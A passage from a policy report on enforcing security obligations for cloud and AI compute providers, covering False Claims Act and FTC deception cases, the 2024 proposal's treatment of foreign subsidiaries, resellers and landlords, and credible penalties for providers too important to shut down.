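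Prosecutors have also charged individuals. The former manager in the Accenture case, who has pleaded not guilty, is charged with major government fraud, wire fraud and obstruction of a federal audit, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOJ Charges Former Executive in Criminal Case Alleging Cybersecurity Compliance Fraud*. However, Hogan Lovells' *DOJ Brings Individual Criminal Charges for FedRAMP Fraud* notes that charges against the security chief of the software company SolarWinds were dismissed in November 2025.

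The False Claims Act has two gaps as a model for AI compute. It protects government money, so a cloud provider that sells only to private AI developers could mislead them about its safeguards without breaking this law. The cases also mostly concern companies accused of claiming payment without meeting a requirement. A provider that weakens a control but still meets its contract hasn't made a false claim, even if it tells nobody about the change.

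### Deceptive security claims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that have no government contracts, because it enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Alston & Bird describe a recent case in which the FTC alleged that Illuminate Education, which stores student data, lacked reasonable safeguards despite earlier warnings and misrepresented its security in public statements and in contracts with school districts.

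The FTC proposed an order against Illuminate in December 2025. It would require regular outside assessments and a yearly certification by the company's head of security, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces 10-Year Information Security Consent Orders*. The proposal included no payment, according to National Law Review. The FTC gave final approval to a modified order on June 5, 2026.

Illusory Systems, which runs a platform for transferring digital assets, settled similar allegations in December 2025. The FTC alleged that the company had misrepresented how securely it developed software. Hackers had exploited a flaw in its code in 2022, and Tilley (2026), in *FTC Settlement Requires Tech Company To Return Millions Stolen by Hackers*, puts the theft at about $186 million. The company agreed to return any recovered money that consumers had not already received.

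A ten-year order is useful against a company that has broken its promises, because it requires regular outside assessments and makes an executive accountable for the result. It does less to deter a company that has not yet been caught. If the order includes no payment, the company keeps what it saved by breaking its promises, though it must pay for better security and the assessors.

A ban on deception also doesn't require a provider to keep its security as strong as before. If a provider's website promises guards at every site and the provider then dismisses them, the promise becomes false, and the FTC could challenge it. But if the provider deleted the promise first, new customers would have no false statement to complain about, although existing customers who had relied on it might argue that the provider misled them by removing it quietly. A provider that never promised guards would face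 even less legal risk, so enforcement against deception can encourage vague policies.

### Data centers abroad

The 2024 proposal would cover a US company's foreign branches, which are part of the company, but not its foreign subsidiaries, which are separate companies it owns. The department agreed to leave subsidiaries out after commenters argued that covering them would exceed the president's order behind the proposal. A US cloud company with a data center in Norway could therefore avoid some of the rules by having a Norwegian subsidiary offer its own service there. If the subsidiary only resold the parent's service, it would probably count as a foreign reseller, and the parent would still have to make sure the subsidiary had a CIP.

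A broader law could require the US parent to report changes at all its subsidiaries and fine it at home if it didn't. American officials would still need Norway's permission to inspect the site. The simplest solution would be for Norwegian officials to inspect it and share the results, but the two governments would need an agreement and similar enough rules.

A foreign provider with no US parent or assets could ignore an American fine. Losing permission to receive American AI chips would be harder to ignore, at least while the provider was still expanding. But that would be a severe penalty for a missed notice, and a provider that lost access might buy chips from another country's suppliers and stop cooperating altogether.

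### Resellers and landlords

Under the 2024 proposal, US resellers would count as providers, so the department could penalize them directly. The department would reach foreign resellers through their US suppliers. A supplier that received evidence that a foreign reseller had no working CIP would have to start closing the reseller's account. If the supplier knew the reseller hadn't fixed the problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

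The official explanation of the proposed rule is stricter than the rule itself. As summarized in Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Proposes Rulemaking on Infrastructure as a Service, Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the explanation would require the supplier to end the relationship within 30 days of receiving the evidence, with no mention of a chance to fix the problem. The rule's more lenient approach seems better for honest mistakes, because cutting off a reseller that failed to check three of its 200 customers would disrupt the other 197.

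A supplier has little reason to look for evidence that would make it lose a customer. The proposal partly addresses this by adopting the export rules' broad definition of knowledge. An authority could also make test purchases through resellers and send the results to the supplier, which could then no longer claim that it didn't know.

Landlords pose a different problem, because the company that controls the servers may not control the building. In one example from the proposal, a US company trains a large AI model for a foreign customer in another company's data center. The US company, rather than the building's owner, has to report the training. That makes sense for a report about a model, since the landlord may not know what its tenants are training.

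Enforcing the duty against the cloud provider makes less sense for physical security. If a landlord saves $2 million by dismissing guards and the authority fines the provider, the landlord keeps the savings unless the lease requires it to pay the fine. The provider may not know about the change. An order to restore the guards would also be useless if the provider has no right to post them at the gate.

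The law should place each duty on the company that controls the measure. The data center's landlord would report changes to fences, guards and entry checks, and the cloud company would report changes to its servers and customer verification. The landlord should also have to tell the cloud company, which could then add a stronger lock or move its most sensitive work. If the authority can't reach a foreign landlord, the cloud company's lease could require the landlord to report changes and restore guards, and let the cloud company leave if the landlord refuses.

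### Providers too important to shut down

Shutting down a large provider would harm its customers. A hospital might lose access to its records, and an AI developer might lose weeks of training. If a shutdown would cost customers $500 million and a weakened security control adds $20 million of expected harm, no sensible authority would order the shutdown. The provider knows this, so threatening a shutdown has little effect.

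Revoking a provider's security certificate or excluding it from public contracts can cause the same problem when the government is a customer, as it was for Microsoft's GCC High. An authority could instead exclude the provider from new contracts and let existing ones run until agencies can switch providers.

Smaller penalties are often more credible. An authority could bar a provider from taking new customers until it restores the control, while letting existing customers keep working. If the ban costs the provider $3 million a month, the total passes $5.7 million in the second month. The ban would still hurt a startup that needs chips and can't find them elsewhere, so the authority might limit it to the affected site.

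Enforcement could also target the specific risk. If a site no longer has enough guards to protect the weights of a highly capable model, the provider could move the weights elsewhere while ordinary customers keep using the site. The provider should pay for the move and for helping customers leave if they no longer trust it.

If a provider still refuses to restore a control, the authority could appoint an outside manager to take over its security while the company keeps operating. Lawmakers would have to create that power in advance, and the manager would need the cooperation of staff who know the systems. A manager who changed the login rules on thousands of machines without their help could cause an outage as damaging as the shutdown the authority was trying to avoid.
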